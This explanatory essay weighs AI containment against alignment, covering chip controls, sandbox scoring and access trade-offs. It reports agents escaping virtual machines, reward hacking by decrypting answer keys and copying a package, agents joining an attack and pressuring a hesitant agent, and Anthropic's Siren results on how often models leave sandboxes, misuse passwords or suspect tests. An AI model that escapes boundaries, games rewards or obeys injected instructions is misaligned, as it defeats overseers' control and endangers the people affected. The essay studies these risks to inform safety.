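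Chips are the best reason to think governments could enforce a limit if they wanted one. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train leading models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and it relies on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. A handful of governments could therefore decide who gets new chips in large numbers, and could require buyers to accept inspections. A data centre that draws as much power as a city is also hard to hide. Enforcing a limit would therefore be much more like controlling enriched uranium than controlling encryption.

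The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have still published some of the best open-weight models. The controls did not keep the technology from spreading. They may have slowed it, since Chinese developers have complained of a chip shortage, but nobody knows how far behind those developers would be without the controls. Smuggling, rented computers in other countries and China's own chip industry all weaken the controls. So does progress in training methods, which lets developers reach the same ability with fewer chips each year. A limit that stops today's most dangerous training run may therefore not stop the same run in three years.

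Chip controls do little about models that already exist, since people can run a finished model on chips they already own. The controls are most promising for preventing a future model that would be too dangerous to have at all. Governments would need to agree on where to stop before anyone trained such a model, and China would have to be among them because it has the money and the engineers to build an alternative supply of chips. By the autumn of 2026, the United States and China had agreed to tell each other about accidents.

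## Is containment enough if the system is not aligned?

Sandboxes, off switches and laws limit what an AI system can do without changing what it tries to do. Such limits can be enough for an unaligned system that is too weak to defeat them, as long as people can check all its output. They offer much less protection against a system that is good at finding security flaws and has wide access to live computer systems. People in this debate disagree about whether containment or alignment should come first and how far one can make up for a lack of the other, but few would rely on either alone.

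### The case for containment first

Suleyman thinks the industry is wrong to put alignment before containment. In a post quoted in the news article *Microsoft AI CEO*, he wrote, "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely." He argues that people cannot steer something they cannot control, so they need to be able to stop a system before they rely on its alignment.

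The best argument for this order is that people can test a boundary. An engineer can check whether the coding agent can reach the payroll files by trying to open them from inside the sandbox, and can repeat the test after every change. Nobody can test the agent's aims so directly. Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that today's models are "very difficult to understand", even though the field of interpretability studies what happens inside them. Developers can watch how a model behaves, but a model with bad aims and no opportunity to act on them may behave just like a model with good ones.

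People can also compare the strength of different boundaries. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scoring scheme that appeared in March 2026 and is still under review. The scheme divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as network access and password handling, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. A layer scores 1 if the agent can ignore it, 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change the settings, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. The executive, who works for a vendor, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have made July's events very different. However, the scores only describe how each layer works, and an agent might still find an unknown flaw in a layer that scores 3.

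Anthropic likewise recommends that engineers design the boundary before steering the model. A boundary limits what an agent can do, while training and instructions only influence how it tends to behave. A boundary also works regardless of where a threat comes from. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, neither a misbehaving model nor an outside attacker can take it from there.

However, the phrase "asking nicely" understates what alignment can do, because training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In Roland Berger's *AI and society*, Suleyman explains that his idea of containment also includes regulation and international collaboration. A company can build a sandbox before it trains a model, but it cannot wait for all these wider measures to be in place.

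### The case for alignment first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divides the ways of controlling a superintelligence into limits on what it can do and methods of shaping what it wants. He regards the limits as temporary and auxiliary. A sealed box or an alarm can protect people while they finish and test a system, but only until the system can defeat it. Good aims would keep protecting people as the system became more capable, because it would not want to harm them even if it could. Bostrom argues that people will eventually have to get a superintelligence's aims right unless they plan to keep it locked up forever.

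Some limits are already weakening. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) relays a warning from the company Trail of Bits, which tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape a virtual machine. The tester had expected it to succeed, but wrote that how often and how it escaped "removed all doubt". An off-the-shelf virtual machine was a reasonable choice for less capable agents, but is now a poor one because agents have become more capable.

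More capable models also find gaps in the rules. Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which test it was taking so it could decrypt the answer key. In Anthropic's experience, stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes than weaker ones but are better at getting round restrictions in ways nobody thought to forbid. Giving models only solvable tasks would not end this. Scientific American reports that some agents in UK AISI's tests exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

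The weakness of this position is that people would have to rely on the system's aims, which they are least able to check. Bostrom himself warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a system with bad aims cooperates while it is weak, because cooperation is its best way to gain freedom, and stops once it is strong enough. If that is possible, years of good behaviour in a box are poor evidence of good aims. His argument also concerns superintelligence, which today's coding agents are far from, and people can keep strengthening the sandboxes those agents run in. Someone could therefore accept his argument about the long run and still put most of this year's effort into containment.

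### Why one supports the other

The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote about this dispute in September 2026, mostly, he said, to assess other people's arguments. His account of that summer's events supports both sides. OpenAI rebuilt its package server without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, which is an ordinary security lapse. But in September another OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot, even though the company had been tightening its controls since July.

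Green also points to evidence from OpenAI's alignment team about self-replicating prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that lead a model to copy them to places where other models will read them. Nobody has yet seen one spread outside tests. Neither containment nor alignment alone would easily stop them, because they could travel through messages that a sandbox permits and could redirect a model whose training was sound.

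Besides restraining bad conduct, good containment can protect an agent's good conduct from pressure by other agents. During the July attack, one agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could be manipulated, since they did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. The first agent would not have faced this pressure if the sandbox had kept the agents apart, as OpenAI intended.

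Verma argues in a December 2026 essay for the Institute for Security and Technology that both approaches also depend on detection, because people can neither contain nor control what they can't see. That is too strong for a completely sealed machine, which can't send out a file whether or not anyone is watching, but much more convincing for the sandboxes companies actually use. Those have openings, and somebody has to notice that an agent is misusing one before anyone can close it. When UK AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations, the institute had no purpose-built system for watching the tests live, Scientific American reports. Isolation can also make detection harder, as it did when Claude Cowork's virtual machine shut out customers' security software.

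### What tighter limits cost

A sealed system is safe partly because it does little. Suppose customers complain that a company's invoices include tax twice, and the company asks its coding agent to fix the error.

| Access | What the agent can do | What people still have to do | The worst the agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed: a copy of the faulty code and no network | Suggest a correction | Find the right code, test the correction, release it and refund customers | Suggest something harmful, which has no effect unless people install it |
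| Workspace: the project folder and the package server | Find the fault, repair it and run the tests | Review and release the repair, and refund customers | Ruin or leak the project's code, or hide something harmful in the repair |
| Live system: the invoice database, payments and the power to release code | The whole job, including refunds | Read a report afterwards | Corrupt every invoice, leak customers' details or send money to the wrong people |

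Suppose the agent saves the company £20 of staff time per job when sealed, £120 with the workspace and £200 with the live system. Moving from the workspace to the live system saves another £80 per job. If the worst outcome on the live system would cost £4 million, the extra access is worth having only if the chance of that outcome on each job is below 80 ÷ 4,000,000, or 1 in 50,000.

The company can improve those odds by making the agent more reliable or by limiting the damage. If a cap on refunds, a backup the agent can't touch and strict limits on outgoing data kept the worst loss to £40,000, the company could accept one failure in every 500 jobs. So reducing the possible damage a hundredfold lets the company tolerate an agent that fails a hundred times as often. But this calculation counts only the company's own losses. If much of the harm falls on customers or strangers, the company will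 be tempted to give the agent more access than it should.

Permissions can also be narrower than those in the table. Claude Cowork lets people share a folder and choose whether Claude can only read it, read and change it, or change files but not delete them. The last setting prevents some accidents with little inconvenience, although Claude can still ruin a file's contents by changing it.

Companies have used improvements in reliability to justify giving models wider access. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access was now routine. It considers the added risk worthwhile because its developers get more done. It also acknowledges that better training makes a failure less likely, while the possible damage only grows as models gain ability and access. If the chance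 of a failure falls to a tenth but the damage a failure could do grows twentyfold, the expected damage doubles. Anthropic does sometimes decide against taking the risk, as in April 2026, when it held back its Mythos Preview model because it judged the possible damage too great.

### How often do models try to leave?

Whether alignment can make up for a weaker boundary depends partly on how often models try to cross one. OpenAI found that its production setup may have reduced outside attacks a hundredfold. Any such reduction came from the agents' surroundings, not from new training, so anyone who runs the same model without that setup, as OpenAI did in July, loses the benefit.

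Anthropic studied models' inclination to escape more directly in Siren, a test it published on 24 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes, each with a deliberate weakness. The researchers gave Claude models routine system-administration jobs and left something useful outside the sandbox, such as a password or an important file. Some jobs were impossible without leaving the sandbox. Some instructions stressed urgency or asked for a thorough search, but none gave permission to leave. A second sandbox around the first prevented any real damage. Because the weakness was easy to find, the test mainly measured whether a model would use it.

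Anthropic's four newest models looked outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, or roughly 10 to 27 scenarios out of 1,700. Anthropic counted a use as misuse only if no reasonable reading of the job would allow it. Two older models, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, misused what they found in 12.7 and 25.8 per cent of scenarios respectively. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) presents these misuse rates as the rates at which models "went rogue", but they leave out the cases in which a model only looked outside.

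Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misuse in which the agent read a password from outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, having concluded that its job allowed this. The researchers saw this as a sign that the model put its job before security.

Models left the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often when the researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules, including one to stop and tell someone if the job needed access the agent did not have. According to Anthropic's announcement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, the new rate for recent models was about 2 per cent or less. The rules worked less well for Mythos 5, which still left in nearly a quarter of scenarios, according to Clubic. This implies that it had left in roughly three quarters or more without the rules.

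A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also reduced how often the agent left it, by 7 to 33 percentage points. The tool gave the agent a permitted way to act on a weakness it had found.

Some of this good behaviour may have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested. In 67 per cent of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be taking a test. The older models, which behaved worse, voiced this suspicion less often. Anthropic doesn't know whether suspicion made the newer models more careful or whether training produced both traits. But voiced suspicion cannot fully explain Sonnet 5.5's lower rate of misuse. Even if all of its misuse happened in the third of scenarios where it voiced no suspicion, its rate there would be less than 5 per cent, still far below the overall rate for Mythos 5. However, a model might suspect a test without writing it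 down, and no one can rule that out by reading its reasoning.

Anthropic cautions that its rates do not estimate how often this happens in real use. It tested only its own models, without the safeguards its products have, and it can't fully explain why the newer ones did better. Training that discourages crossing boundaries explains part of the change, but not enough to account for Mythos 5.2's result. A developer that doesn't know why a model improved can't be sure that the next model will keep the improvement.

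### Would fewer attempts make a weak boundary good enough?

The expected number of breaches is the number of runs, times the chance that an agent tries to get out, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a company runs its agents a million times a year, one run in 10,000 includes an escape attempt, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The company should expect ten breaches a year. If attempts become 100 times rarer, it should expect one breach every ten years. In this calculation, making attempts 100 times less likely to succeed would have the same effect.

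But how often agents attempt a breach can change suddenly while the boundary stays the same. In Anthropic's test with a tricked employee, Claude followed the harmful instructions in 24 of 25 trials. If attackers tricked the company's staff in 1,000 of its million runs and the agents complied as often, there would be 960 attempts. If one in ten succeeded, there would be about 96 breaches, which the agents' good intentions would have done almost nothing to prevent.

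Attempts may also come at once, because copies of a model share the same weights and tend to react alike. In July, more than 90 per cent of the agents already established on the message board soon joined the attack. An average of one attempt a year might therefore mean decades of good behaviour, with no small incidents for the company to learn from, followed by many attempts on the same day by agents that can help one another.

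A lower rate of attempts can justify a weaker boundary when the possible loss is small, reversible, and likely to be noticed quickly. The sealed version of the invoice job easily meets those conditions, and the workspace version could meet them if the company keeps backups and reviews each repair. Hacking tests on an unreleased model don't meet them, nor do jobs that give an agent access to a leading model's weights, since nobody can reliably recall a copy.

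Weak boundaries are especially risky during training, because exploiting them can change the model itself. OpenAI found that an agent being trained to recreate a software package used a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface to reach the original package, copied it into its answer, and received a high reward. Rewards like this can make attempts to bypass a boundary more frequent, which undermines the case for accepting a weak boundary on the grounds that attempts are rare.
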